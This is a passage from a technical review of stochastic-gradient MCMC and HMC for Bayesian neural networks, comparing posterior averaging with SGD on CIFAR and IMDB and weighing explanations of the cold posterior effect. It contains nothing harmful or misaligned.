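Cyclical SGLD made 19 per cent fewer errors than SGD on CIFAR-10 and 13 per cent fewer on CIFAR-100. Those gaps are many times the standard errors, and the samplers used no more training epochs than SGD, though each prediction needs 12 runs of the network instead of one. The result also held under different schedules. The CIFAR-10 error stayed between 4.08 and 4.34 per cent with two or five cycles, or with the noise-free share of each cycle at 70 or 90 per cent.

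The evidence for plain SGLD is much weaker. It beat SGD by 0.09 points on CIFAR-10, which is less than SGD's standard error. On CIFAR-100 it beat SGD by 0.38 points but trailed SGD with momentum, the more common way to train image networks.

### Why plain SGLD gained so little

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the cyclical sampler visiting several modes of the posterior, while plain SGLD stayed in one. They give several kinds of evidence, all from CIFAR-100 except the last.

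They first took 12 samples from each sampler and plotted them in two dimensions using multidimensional scaling, which matches the distances between points to the distances between weight settings as closely as possible. The cyclical samples formed four clusters, one per cycle, and the plain samples formed a single cluster.

They then moved in a straight line from one sample to another, measuring the test error of the network at each point on the way:

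w(λ) = λw₁ + (1 − λ)w₂, with λ going from 0 to 1

The error spiked midway between cyclical samples from neighbouring cycles but changed smoothly between plain SGLD samples, as one would expect if those samples all lay in the same basin.

Neither test proves that the networks predict differently. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change the function a network computes, so two settings of the weights can be far apart, with a spike between them, and still give identical predictions. The errors of the averages are better evidence. A single cyclical sample had a higher test error than a single plain SGLD sample, but the average of the cyclical samples had a clearly lower error. Samples that are individually worse can only give a better average if they make their mistakes on different images.

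Independent chains support the same explanation, because plain SGLD did well once it had several starting points. Four chains, each trained from its own start for 200 epochs, reached 4.15 per cent error on CIFAR-10 and 20.29 per cent on CIFAR-100, against 5.20 and 23.23 for one chain. This took 800 epochs in total, however. When four chains shared 200 epochs, the CIFAR-10 error was 6.03 per cent, because none of them had time to train properly. The cyclical schedule avoids this by starting each cycle from a network that is already trained.

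Lack of variety among samples is still a recognised weakness of SG-MCMC. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, say it is why SG-MCMC often fails to replace deep ensembles, which they say usually do better on both accuracy and uncertainty when training time is no concern. They write each weight matrix as a product of three matrices, W = PVQ, and sample the three factors. The factors rescale the gradient, which lengthens the sampler's moves without the instability of a larger step size. The factors are multiplied back together after sampling, so prediction takes no more computation than before. Kim and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between successive samples, and this bound grows with the number of factors. An upper bound does not guarantee that the sampler moves farther, but in their image-classification tests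 the method produced more varied predictions than standard SG-MCMC.

Zhang and colleagues describe their algorithm as sampling at temperature T = 1, but they ran all the network experiments in the table at T of about 0.0045, a value they took from earlier work without tuning. At that temperature the injected noise has a standard deviation about 15 times smaller than sampling from the Bayesian posterior requires. When they varied the temperature for cyclical SGLD, the error was lowest at T = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and at T = 0.01 on CIFAR-100. The samples in the table therefore came from a much sharpened posterior, and the sampler was close to plain SGD with a cyclical learning rate. Snapshot ensembles, which use the same cycles without noise, came within 0.3 points of the sampler's results on both datasets.

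### An almost exact sampler at T = 1

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on an image network of practical size at T = 1, where the target is the posterior defined by Bayes' rule. They compared HMC with SGD, a deep ensemble and several SG-MCMC methods.

The network was a 20-layer ResNet with filter response normalisation in place of batch normalisation. A smooth activation function replaced the usual one, which has a kink at zero, because HMC accepts more of its moves when the posterior is smooth. Every method used the same 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a number that divides evenly among the 512 processors, without data augmentation.

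HMC gives the weights a random momentum, follows the resulting motion across the energy surface for a fixed time, and accepts or rejects the end point. Izmailov and colleagues set the time to πσ/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the prior. If the posterior were a Gaussian of width σ in every direction, each weight would oscillate, and this time would be a quarter of a cycle. The end point would depend only on the random momentum, so each sample would be independent of the last. With a prior variance of 1/5, the time is 0.702. At a step size of 0.00001 that takes 70,248 steps, each of which needs the gradient over the whole training set. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, for 720 in all.

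The choice of time assumes that the posterior is about as wide as the prior. That was true for most weights, whose values varied across the HMC samples about as much as the prior alone would allow. This is perhaps the best single argument for averaging. The training images hardly narrow down most of the weights, taken one at a time, so the value SGD settles on is one of many that would have worked. Some of that freedom has no effect on predictions, so the accuracy figures are still needed.

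Nobody can prove that a sampler has found all of a posterior like this one, and Izmailov and colleagues do not claim to have done so. They compared the chains using R̂, a standard diagnostic that is close to 1 when each chain varies as much by itself as all the chains do together. R̂ was below 1.1 for 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images. It was very large for some weights, so the chains had not covered the same regions of weight space, although they made similar predictions.

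The SGLD run also used T = 1, with a constant step size and minibatches of 80 images. It ran for 10,000 epochs and saved one network every ten epochs after the first 1,000, for a total of 900. The single SGD network trained for 500 epochs, and the deep ensemble averaged 50 such networks. Izmailov and colleagues chose each method's step size and weight penalty by validation accuracy. The figures below are means over three runs. Agreement and total variation measure how close each method's predictions are to HMC's.

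| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SGD network | 83.44 | 85.48 | 0.190 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49 | 91.52 | 0.115 |
| SGLD | 89.32 | 91.54 | 0.110 |
| SGHMC | 89.38 | 91.98 | 0.109 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.63 | 92.67 | 0.099 |
| Cyclical SGHMC with preconditioning | 87.46 | 90.96 | 0.111 |
| HMC | 89.64 | 94.01 | 0.074 |

SGLD misclassified an average of 1,068 of the 10,000 test images, and the single network misclassified 1,656. SGLD also beat the ensemble of 50 networks by 0.83 points, with less than half as much training. HMC was ahead of SGLD by only 0.32 points, about as much as either method varied between runs.

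Plain SGLD did far better here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and the cyclical schedule added little. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues' plain sampler collected samples for 50 epochs with very weak noise, while this one did so for 9,000 epochs with the full noise of T = 1, which gave it much more opportunity to move away from where it started. It may also not have needed to jump between separate modes. Izmailov and colleagues took a flat slice of the posterior through three samples from one HMC chain and saw three peaks that looked isolated, although the chain had travelled from one to the next. Paths of high probability can curve around a barrier on the straight line between two samples, so such a barrier does not always prevent a sampler from getting across.

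Izmailov and colleagues also varied the width of the Gaussian prior on CIFAR-10 and on IMDB, a set of film reviews classified as positive or negative. Posterior averaging beat the SGD network at every width they tried, even though these HMC runs kept only 40 samples. This makes it less likely that the advantage came from a prior that happened to suit one dataset. On CIFAR-100 and IMDB, HMC had the best accuracy and log-likelihood of all the methods, and on IMDB no other temperature did better than T = 1. The single SGD network also had the worst calibration on the image datasets. On corrupted images, however, HMC lost its lead.

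Some evidence also suggests that careful simulation helps prediction. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC for 50 iterations at four step sizes on CIFAR-10 and kept every proposed move, including those the accept-or-reject test would have rejected. At the smallest step, the test would have accepted 72.2 per cent of moves on average, and the averaged prediction had an NLL of 0.331. At the next two sizes, the acceptance rate fell to 46.3 and then 22.2 per cent, while the NLL rose only to 0.341. At the largest step, the rate was 12.5 per cent and the NLL was 0.895. Large simulation errors therefore do a lot of harm, but moderate ones barely change the NLL.

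### How close SGLD comes to the posterior average

A high accuracy does not show that SGLD found the same answer as HMC, since two methods can be right equally often on different images. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method and HMC put the same class first. Total variation compares all the probabilities:

total variation = (1/n) Σᵢ ½ Σ_c |p(c | xᵢ) − q(c | xᵢ)|

Here n is the number of test images, c runs over the classes, and p and q are the two methods' averaged predictions. Suppose HMC gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and SGLD gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The two agree on the top class, but the total variation between them is 0.2, because turning one prediction into the other means moving a fifth of the probability.

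One HMC chain predicted the same class as the other two chains combined on 94.01 per cent of images, with a total variation of 0.074. Those figures are a practical limit for methods that use less computation. SGLD agreed with HMC on 91.54 per cent of images, so it chose a different class on about one image in twelve, compared with one in seventeen for a separate HMC chain and one in seven for the single SGD network. SGLD is therefore much closer to the posterior average than a point estimate is, but it does not reproduce it.

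The ensemble of 50 separately trained networks, which does no posterior sampling, was almost as close as SGLD. Its agreement was 91.52 per cent and its total variation 0.115, against 91.54 per cent and 0.110 for SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble was closer than SGLD and SGHMC on total variation for clean images, but their table shows the opposite order. They also warn against drawing conclusions about true Bayesian networks from SG-MCMC results.

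Accuracy did not track closeness to HMC either. The preconditioned cyclical sampler matched SGLD's total variation from HMC, 0.111, but was almost two points less accurate. We therefore should not credit SGLD's 89.32 per cent accuracy to its fidelity to Bayes' rule. The HMC result is stronger evidence for Bayes' rule, because HMC was the most careful sampler available and reached the highest accuracy without sharpening.

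### How good was the single network?

All these gains depend on the single network used for comparison, and 83.44 per cent is a low accuracy for CIFAR-10. Wenzel and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 by SGD with data augmentation to 92.22 per cent accuracy, 2.6 points above the HMC average, using a tiny fraction of the computation. Augmentation probably explains most of the difference, though their network also used batch normalisation and a larger training set, which may have contributed.

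Izmailov and colleagues had good reason to leave out data augmentation, which makes the posterior's definition unclear. Their experiment is a sound test of whether the Bayesian average beats a point estimate under identical conditions. But because ordinary training uses augmentation, the result is little help in deciding whether to replace an ordinary, well-trained network with an average.

The missing augmentation probably also inflated the gain. A network that sees each training image in only one form can fit the image's accidental details, and which details it fits varies between runs. Averaging removes the resulting errors very effectively, so it helps more when there are many of them. Over the three runs, the SGD network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.14 points, compared with 0.10 for the ensemble of 50. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the single SGD network classified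 94.71 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and cyclical SGLD improved on it by one point instead of six.

Recent work does not seem to have settled the matter with a stronger baseline. In 2026, Sommer and colleagues, who proposed the microcanonical samplers, tested several methods on CIFAR-10 using a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights and filter response normalisation. Each sampler ran a single chain of 10,000 sampling steps and kept one sample every 100 steps.

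| Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 85.41 ± 0.87 | 0.439 |
| SGHMC, scale-adapted | 87.17 ± 0.37 | 0.387 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 88.38 ± 0.38 | 0.365 |
| Microcanonical, preconditioned | 88.58 ± 0.40 | 0.355 |
| Laplace approximation | 89.15 ± 0.36 | 0.453 |

Every sampler beat the single network on both scores, and cyclical SGLD was three points more accurate. But the single network was trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and its accuracy is more than nine points below that of Zhang and colleagues' SGD network of the same basic design. Even the best sampler in the table is six points below that SGD network. The comparison shows, unsurprisingly, that sampling improves on a mediocre network.

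The Laplace approximation in the last row gives a further reason for caution. It fits a Gaussian around one trained solution, so it explores only the area immediately around a point estimate. It had its own training settings, with 300 epochs, and the highest accuracy of all, but its NLL was worse than the single network's. Better training of the single network would plausibly have closed much of the accuracy gap, while the samplers might have kept their advantage in NLL.

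Sommer and colleagues also tested a small language model with 10.8 million weights, which predicts the next character in a modernised text of Shakespeare. At the best step size, averaging over a single SGHMC chain raised the share of correct predictions from the single network's 52.8 per cent to 54.4 per cent and lowered the NLL per character from about 1.62 to 1.55. This baseline, too, lacked a common safeguard against overfitting, because they had disabled dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain also depended on the step size, and at ten times the best value the sampler's average predicted only 24.7 per cent of characters correctly, less than half the single network's share.

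## The case that the posterior must be sharpened first

Zhang and colleagues' posterior average outperformed a well-trained network, but their sampler ran at a posterior temperature (T) of about 0.0045. Izmailov and colleagues' average outperformed a single network at T = 1, the temperature that Bayes' rule gives, but they used no data augmentation, which left that network weak. Wenzel and colleagues had already tested a posterior average at T = 1 with ordinary augmentation, and it did worse than a tuned SGD network.

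Wenzel and colleagues sampled a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 1,500 epochs and averaged 27 networks. At temperature T = 1, the average classified 88.2 per cent of test images correctly, against 92.22 per cent for one SGD network trained for 200 epochs. The average made about 50 per cent more errors, despite more than seven times as many epochs of training. When they lowered T below about 0.1, accuracy and negative log-likelihood (NLL) both improved markedly. The improvement lasted down to T = 0.0001, where the average beat the single network too. The Brier score and expected calibration error also improved at low temperatures. They called this the cold posterior effect, meaning that predictions are best at some temperature below 1.

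They found the same pattern on the IMDB film reviews, using a network with convolutional and recurrent layers and an average of seven samples. The best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Their SGD baseline overfitted, and they reported its best test score from any epoch, which gave it an unfair advantage. This doesn't affect the comparison between temperatures.

### What a low temperature does to the posterior

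Sampling at temperature T means sampling from

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

Raising the likelihood to the power 1/T is equivalent to counting every training example 1/T times. At T = 0.01, the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 carry the weight of 5 million. Cooling also raises the prior to the power 1/T, which turns a Gaussian of variance σ² into one of variance Tσ². Wenzel and colleagues used a variance of 1, so at T = 0.01 their effective prior had a variance of 0.01, close to the one implied by the weight decay of their SGD baseline. Some of the benefit of cooling could therefore come from the narrower prior.

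Cooling a Gaussian posterior to temperature T multiplies the standard deviation of each weight by √T. It also lowers the samples' typical energy above the minimum from d/2 to Td/2, where d is the number of weights. As a result, each network fits the training data better, and the networks differ less from one another. At T = 0 all the probability is on the weights with the highest posterior density, so the average becomes a point estimate.

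Some methods raise only the likelihood to the power 1/T. With a Gaussian prior, this is equivalent to sharpening the whole posterior if the prior variance is also adjusted. At T = 0.01, for example, sharpening the whole posterior with a prior variance of 1 is the same as sharpening only the likelihood with a prior variance of 0.01.

If the prior and likelihood describe how the data arose, and the sampler is accurate, Bayesian averaging at T = 1 should predict at least as well on average as averaging at any other temperature. An optimal temperature below 1 therefore points to a fault in the sampler, the likelihood or the prior, or in several of them.

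### Earlier successes that had sharpened the posterior

Wenzel and colleagues found that many successful earlier results used low temperatures, often with little comment. Li and co-authors sampled at T = 1/√n in 2016 because of an implementation mistake. Zhang and colleagues' temperature of 0.0045 comes from the same formula with n = 50,000, and this was also unintentional in their original code. Heek and Kalchbrenner counted the data five times, which gives T = 1/5, and offered data augmentation as an approximate justification. Leimkuhler and co-authors used temperatures below 0.001.

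Variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it, has an equivalent setting, a multiplier on the objective's penalty for differing from the prior. A multiplier below 1 sharpens the likelihood by the same factor. Published multipliers ranged from 1/2 down to 0.00001, the lowest used by Ashukha and colleagues. In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which a Bayesian neural network did well at T = 1.

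Zhang and colleagues added a study of temperature when they revised their paper. They found that the best values were 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, and this tenfold difference matters for some of the explanations below.

### Is the sampler at fault?

A biased sampler could produce a cold posterior effect by itself. Minibatch noise and large steps act like a higher temperature, so lowering T could compensate for them. Wenzel and colleagues tested this in several ways.

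Besides the kinetic temperature of the momenta, they checked the configurational temperature, which is the average product of each weight and its energy gradient. Under exact sampling it equals T. For a single Gaussian weight with energy w²/2, the product is w², so the check tests whether the samples have the right variance. On CIFAR-10 at T = 1, the value was 0.94 with both preconditioning and the cyclical schedule, and 1.7 with neither. The main experiments used both.

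They also built a problem on which T = 1 has to be best. They drew small networks from the prior, with one to three layers of ten units, used them to generate the labels, and sampled the posterior with full-batch SG-MCMC and with HMC. Both samplers predicted best at T = 1, so leaving out the accept-or-reject test didn't make a sharper posterior predict better there. However, these networks were much smaller than a ResNet, and the test used no minibatches.

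The CIFAR-10 runs were repeated with batches of 32, 64, 128 and 256 images to examine minibatch noise. A temperature below 1 was best for every batch size. The smallest batches gave the best NLL, which is surprising because their gradients are the noisiest.

Perhaps 27 networks are too few to average at T = 1, where the samples vary most. Wenzel and colleagues estimated what an endless run would achieve by fitting the test NLL of an average over S networks to

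C(S) = C(∞) + a₁/S + a₂/S²

The limit C(∞) was 0.341 for CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.358 for the actual average. More samples would help a little, but not enough to match the cold posteriors.

Finally, they trained a network with SGD, ran the sampler from it for 500 epochs, and then went back to SGD. The network recovered its original accuracy, so SGD could still reach good solutions from where the sampler had left it.

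Izmailov and colleagues still regard the sampler as a possible cause, since SGLD's predictions depend heavily on the step size and batch size. But Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, give a good reason to doubt that sampler error is the main cause on CIFAR-10. They used the same sampler as Wenzel and colleagues and saw no cold posterior effect once they switched off augmentation, so either the sampler is accurate enough in that setting or its errors do not make sharpening useful. They also cite work by Adlam and co-authors on Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula. A cold posterior effect can appear even there if the model assumes too much noise in the data, so the effect doesn't require inaccurate sampling, though inaccurate sampling may be able to cause it.

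### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation, at two temperatures and with two kinds of normalisation layer.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 (%) | Accuracy at T = 0.1 (%) | NLL at T = 1 | NLL at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.46 | 91.12 | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.47 | 89.63 | 0.434 | 0.317 |
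| Batch | No | 86.93 | 85.20 | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.27 | 80.84 | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling raised accuracy by about four points with augmentation but lowered it by two to three points without it, and the NLL followed the same pattern. The type of normalisation did not affect the direction of the change. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the cold posterior effect is largely an artefact of augmentation.

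Their table can also be read less favourably for the Bayesian side. With batch normalisation, augmentation added half a point of accuracy at T = 1 and almost six points at T = 0.1. Augmentation is one of the most effective tools in image classification, yet it improves the posterior at T = 1 very little. The sharpened posterior with augmentation gave the best result in the table.

Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar check, replacing batch normalisation and removing augmentation. The best accuracy, 87.8 per cent, came at T of about 0.02, compared with 87.1 per cent at T = 1. With errors of 0.16 and 0.13 points, the gap is probably real but small, and the NLL was the same at both temperatures. They called the experiment slightly inconclusive but still held that the effect remained. Izmailov and colleagues cite their plot of these results as evidence that it vanished.

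*Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues, 2021) rejects the common explanation that augmentation matters so much because it supplies extra data, which should narrow the posterior. If every altered copy counted as a new data point, there would be no principled way to choose how many copies to count. Rotations alone offer infinitely many, and counting them all would leave the prior with no influence. The copies also share one label, which a person gave to the original image, so they aren't independent observations.

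A second answer is that ordinary augmentation doesn't define a valid likelihood. In effect, training averages the logarithm of the correct class's probability over random alterations of the image. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one crop of a photograph and 0.3 on another, with "dog" as the only alternative. Averaging the logarithms and exponentiating gives √(0.9 × 0.3) = 0.52 for cat and √(0.1 × 0.7) = 0.26 for dog. These add up to 0.78 instead of 1, and the shortfall varies from image to image. This faulty likelihood could explain why the posterior at T = 1 predicts poorly.

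Nabarro and colleagues corrected the likelihood to test whether the effect would disappear. Their main version averages the probabilities over the altered copies before taking the logarithm, which gives 0.6 and 0.4 in the example. Another version averages the logits, the raw outputs that the network turns into probabilities. If one crop gives logits of 10 and −10 and the other gives −1 and 1, the averaged logits put more than 99.9 per cent on the first class, while the averaged probabilities put only 56 per cent on it. Averaging probabilities therefore penalises a network that changes its answer from crop to crop much more than averaging logits does.

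With unlimited random augmentations, eight augmented copies per image give a close lower bound on the valid likelihood. With a fixed set of eight augmentations, chosen before training, the likelihood is exact. Nabarro and colleagues sampled a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 60 cycles of 50 epochs and averaged 300 networks. Like Izmailov and colleagues, they found almost no cold posterior effect without augmentation. They then tested the valid likelihood with averaged logits and with averaged probabilities, each using fixed and unlimited augmentations. The effect persisted in three of these four cases. The exception was averaged logits with fixed augmentations, which performed worst. Averaged probabilities with unlimited augmentations performed best, at T = 0.001.

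So an invalid likelihood cannot fully explain the cold posterior effect. Nabarro and colleagues also turn the argument of Izmailov and colleagues around. They argue that Bayes' rule guarantees the best predictions only when the model is right. Augmentation improves predictions so much that a model including it is probably nearer the truth, and we learn little from the absence of the effect in a worse model. This is a reasonable argument for caring about the effect, but it doesn't establish that labels arise by averaging over crops. Their model may be wrong in some other way that makes T = 1 perform badly.

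*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) offers another explanation, in which augmentation strengthens the cold posterior effect when the altered images carry extra information about the process that generates the data. The training loss then tracks the true loss more closely, so it should get more weight than Bayes' rule gives it at T = 1. This explanation does not depend on whether the augmented likelihood is valid.

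### Labels that several people had to agree on

In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, Aitchison (2020) argues that the posterior needs sharpening because the likelihood ignores how people built the datasets. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 had instructions to drop any image they were unsure about, and Krizhevsky then checked every label. ImageNet's makers required several paid labellers to agree. The remaining images are unusually clear and their labels unusually reliable.

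In Aitchison's simplified model, S people label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all choose the same class. If the network's probability for one person saying "cat" is p, the probability that all S say it is p^S. With S = 3 and p = 0.9, all three say "cat" with probability 0.729, all three say "dog" with probability 0.001, and they disagree with probability 0.27. Requiring agreement multiplies each image's log-likelihood by S, as a likelihood temperature of T = 1/S would. Under this model, a cold posterior is roughly the correct Bayesian posterior for a curated dataset.

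Aitchison argues for using the full probability p^S because agreement is itself evidence about the weights. If people agree about an image, the boundary between the classes probably doesn't run near it. One could object that we only ever see images on which people agreed, so we should use the probability of "cat" given agreement, 0.729/0.730. But this discards the information about the boundary, and the formula is just the ordinary classifier with its logits multiplied by S, which wouldn't explain sharpening.

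The equivalence with T = 1/S is only approximate, because a full treatment also needs the discarded images, which nobody kept. Aitchison tested the consequences on artificial data from a Gaussian process. T = 1 was best when the calculation included the discarded images, and about best when training left them out but testing included them. The best temperature fell to roughly 1/S only when both the training and the test data consisted of agreed images and the calculation did not account for the curation. In this model, sharpening helps largely because the test set is curated the same way as the training set, as it is in CIFAR-10.

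Three experiments with SGLD on real images support the theory to different degrees.

The most direct test used Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy. Aitchison made one dataset of 12,500 random galaxies and another of the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most, and trained on 2,500 from each. Cooling changed the test error and the log-likelihood by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies, but by only about 20 per cent on the random ones.

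A second experiment used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Cooling helped a great deal with the usual single label per image, but far less with all 50. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 50 labels per image make the likelihood about 50 times stronger, much as a temperature of 1/50 would. Aitchison acknowledges this, and argues that Bayes' rule requires using all the available labels.

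In the third experiment, he replaced some of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. As the share of wrong labels grew, the cold posterior effect shrank, vanished and eventually reversed. This result fits the curation theory, but it also fits any theory in which the standard likelihood implies more label noise than CIFAR-10 contains.

Noci and colleagues tested the curation theory directly. They produced a cold posterior effect by curating a dataset artificially, but it didn't arise in a real curated dataset. The augmentation results are also a problem for the theory, because sharpening does not help on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, even though the labels are just as clean. Clean labels may well strengthen the effect, but they do not seem sufficient to cause it on CIFAR-10. Aitchison himself expected several causes and advised against treating a very low best temperature as normal.

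### How much label noise the likelihood assumes

*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) makes the point about noise without referring to labellers. Suppose we are estimating the class probabilities of one image and begin with every combination of probabilities equally likely. This prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which has a number called the concentration for each class, here set to 1. Observing a label adds 1 to the concentration of that class, and the expected probability of a class is its share of the total. With 100 classes, the observed label then has an expected probability of 2/101, or about 2 per cent. A model with this prior would therefore treat labels as very noisy, giving the other 99 classes a combined probability of about 98 per cent, even for an image in its training set.

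Sharpening adds 1/T instead of 1 to the concentration of the observed class. At T = 0.01 the expected probability of the observed label rises to 101/200, or about 50 per cent. Kapoor and colleagues also propose getting the same effect without changing the temperature, by lowering the concentration of the classes that were not observed. If the observed class stays at 2 and the other 99 fall to 0.01, its expected probability becomes 67 per cent. The assumption of little label noise is then explicit in the model, and users can sample the posterior at T = 1.

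This account fits Zhang and colleagues' two temperatures well. The observed label has an expected probability of 55 per cent with ten classes and T = 0.1, and about 50 per cent with 100 classes and T = 0.01. The best temperature fell tenfold as the number of classes rose tenfold, which is roughly what keeping that probability constant requires. The curation theory, by contrast, would need about ten times as many labellers for CIFAR-100 as for CIFAR-10. But two temperatures from one study are weak evidence, particularly because that study used augmentation.

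The calculation also treats each image separately and starts from a uniform prior over its class probabilities. In a neural network, the weights connect all the images, and a Gaussian prior on the weights implies a prior over class probabilities that is far from uniform. When Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNet-20 networks at random from their prior, each typical network put most of its probability on the same few classes for every image. Izmailov and colleagues also suggest that wide priors favour very confident classifiers. So the Dirichlet calculation explains why sharpening reduces assumed noise, but not how much assumed noise a particular network starts with.

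### The prior

Wenzel and colleagues took those random draws as evidence that their prior, a Gaussian with variance 1 on every weight, is a poor one. In classical statistics a poor prior often matters little because the data soon outweigh it, but a neural network can have more weights than training examples, and then the prior keeps its influence.

The simplest fix would be to change the prior's variance. Wenzel and colleagues tried several variances for ResNet-20, and a temperature well below 1 worked best with each. With a variance of 0.001, the network did badly at every temperature. This result is strong evidence against the suspicion that cooling helps on CIFAR-10 only because it narrows the prior. They also found that the best temperature was lower for deeper and wider networks, as one would expect if the prior's influence grows with the number of weights.

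The energy contains one likelihood term for each of the n training examples but only one prior term, so the prior matters most when n is small. Wenzel and colleagues compared posterior averaging at T = 1 with SGD on the same energy as n shrank. The average coped better than SGD with small n on CIFAR-10 but worse on the film reviews. The researchers judged the result inconclusive but thought it somewhat implicated the prior.

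Noci and colleagues refined the test by measuring the best temperature on random subsets of different sizes, keeping the number of gradient steps the same. The effect should be stronger on small subsets if a bad prior causes it, but the best temperature should stay the same if clean labels cause it, because a random subset has labels as clean as the full set. Their results strongly linked the effect to the prior.

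Changing the shape of the prior has given mixed results. According to Noci and colleagues, Fortuin and colleagues (2022) found that heavy-tailed priors, which allow a few large weights, improved fully connected networks and reduced the cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks, such priors could remove the effect but improved predictions less. Priors that let neighbouring weights in an image filter vary together improved a ResNet on CIFAR-10, but Nabarro and colleagues note that they made the effect larger. If a bad prior were the main cause, a prior that improves predictions should have reduced the effect. On the film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues found little difference between priors at T = 1, with an accuracy of 86.6 per cent for a Gaussian and 86.9 per cent for a heavier-tailed logistic prior.

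Low temperatures also help outside classification. In *Priors Matter* (2025), a study of Bayesian deep Q-learning, performance on a set of small Atari-like games rose clearly as the temperature fell, over 50 runs at each temperature. The network learns from its own experience of the games, without curated labels, so curation can't be the cause there.

### Two experiments on the same film reviews

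The film reviews are a useful test because the network needs no augmentation or batch normalisation, so its likelihood is valid. Wenzel and colleagues found a clear cold posterior effect on these reviews, and Noci and colleagues rely on that result to argue that the effect can arise without augmentation.

Izmailov and colleagues found the opposite with the same architecture. They ran HMC at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, keeping 40 samples at each. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, and beat both a single SGD network and a deep ensemble. Only the calibration error was slightly better at lower temperatures.

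The experiments differ partly in their samplers, as HMC uses full batches and corrects its errors. Checks by Wenzel and colleagues suggested that the film-review posterior is hard to simulate, and that without preconditioning and a cyclical schedule their sampler did little better than guessing.

Wenzel and colleagues also used a wider prior, giving each weight a variance of 1, whereas Izmailov and colleagues used 1/40 (or 1/50, according to their appendix). Cooling a prior of variance 1 to T = 1/40 gives it an effective variance of 1/40, and that temperature is within the range that Wenzel and colleagues found best. Part of the apparent benefit of sharpening may therefore have come from the narrower prior. Nobody seems to have separated the two effects on this dataset by running the same sampler with both variances over the full range of temperatures.

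A third result suggests that neither difference is the full explanation. When Izmailov and colleagues ran Wenzel and colleagues' film-review code with its default settings, they got 85.5 per cent accuracy and an NLL of 0.35 at T = 1. Wenzel and colleagues had reported 81 per cent and 0.45. If the defaults include the variance of 1, the poor reported score depended on something else in the setup, such as the batch size. Either way, the film reviews are weak evidence for a general cold posterior effect. The CIFAR-10 evidence is much stronger because Izmailov and colleagues reproduced that result with the same code.

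### Other ways of approximating the posterior

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared methods that need less computation than long sampling runs. They tested four families of prior at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ on handwritten digits, images of clothing and CIFAR-10. They left out data augmentation so that its effect would not be confused with the other effects, and tuned the training settings separately for every combination.

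The results depended little on which of the four priors was used but heavily on the method. Mean-field variational inference, which fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, showed a pronounced cold posterior effect and gave the weakest results even at its best temperature. The Laplace approximation was less consistent, and Cheng and colleagues call its effect pronounced in their results but mixed in their conclusion. Methods that train several networks together and push them apart depended much less on temperature, and often matched or beat the single SGD network.

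Since this study used no augmentation, the effect in mean-field inference must have another cause. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Odgers and co-authors, also from 2026, showing that mean-field inference can make the weights vary too little and the predictions vary too much. Cooling partly corrects the predictions. This mismatch comes from the approximation, so the exact posterior need not have it.

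Cheng and colleagues did not test SGLD or any other SG-MCMC method, so we can't infer from their results how much sharpening SGLD needs. The results do show that a cold posterior effect under one method is poor evidence about other methods or the exact posterior. Their finding about priors may not carry over to SG-MCMC either, since Fortuin and co-authors found that heavy-tailed priors helped with SG-MCMC but made little difference with mean-field inference.

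### What is settled

Wenzel, Izmailov, Nabarro and their colleagues all found that, for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with standard augmentation, minibatch samplers predict better at a temperature well below 1. Without augmentation, the effect is small or absent. Noci and colleagues also produced it with augmentation alone, artificial curation alone, or a bad prior alone, so a single cause or repair is unlikely to cover every case.

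It is unclear whether an accurate sampler would still prefer a low temperature when the model includes augmentation properly. Izmailov and colleagues used an accurate sampler but left augmentation to future work. Nabarro and colleagues included augmentation through a valid likelihood, but they used a minibatch sampler. Its temperature diagnostics looked right, but they cannot prove that it covered the posterior. Running HMC on the exact likelihood with eight fixed augmentations per image would come closest to an answer, but each step would take roughly eight times the already enormous computation.

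In practice, people who use SGLD on images today tune the temperature on held-out data, along with the step size. That weakens the theoretical case for the method. At T = 0.001 the posterior counts every image a thousand times, and its samples are close to ordinary trained networks. If their average still beats a single network, the gain may come from averaging several good networks, whether or not they came from a posterior.

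## The case that the gain is ordinary ensembling, and what each sample costs

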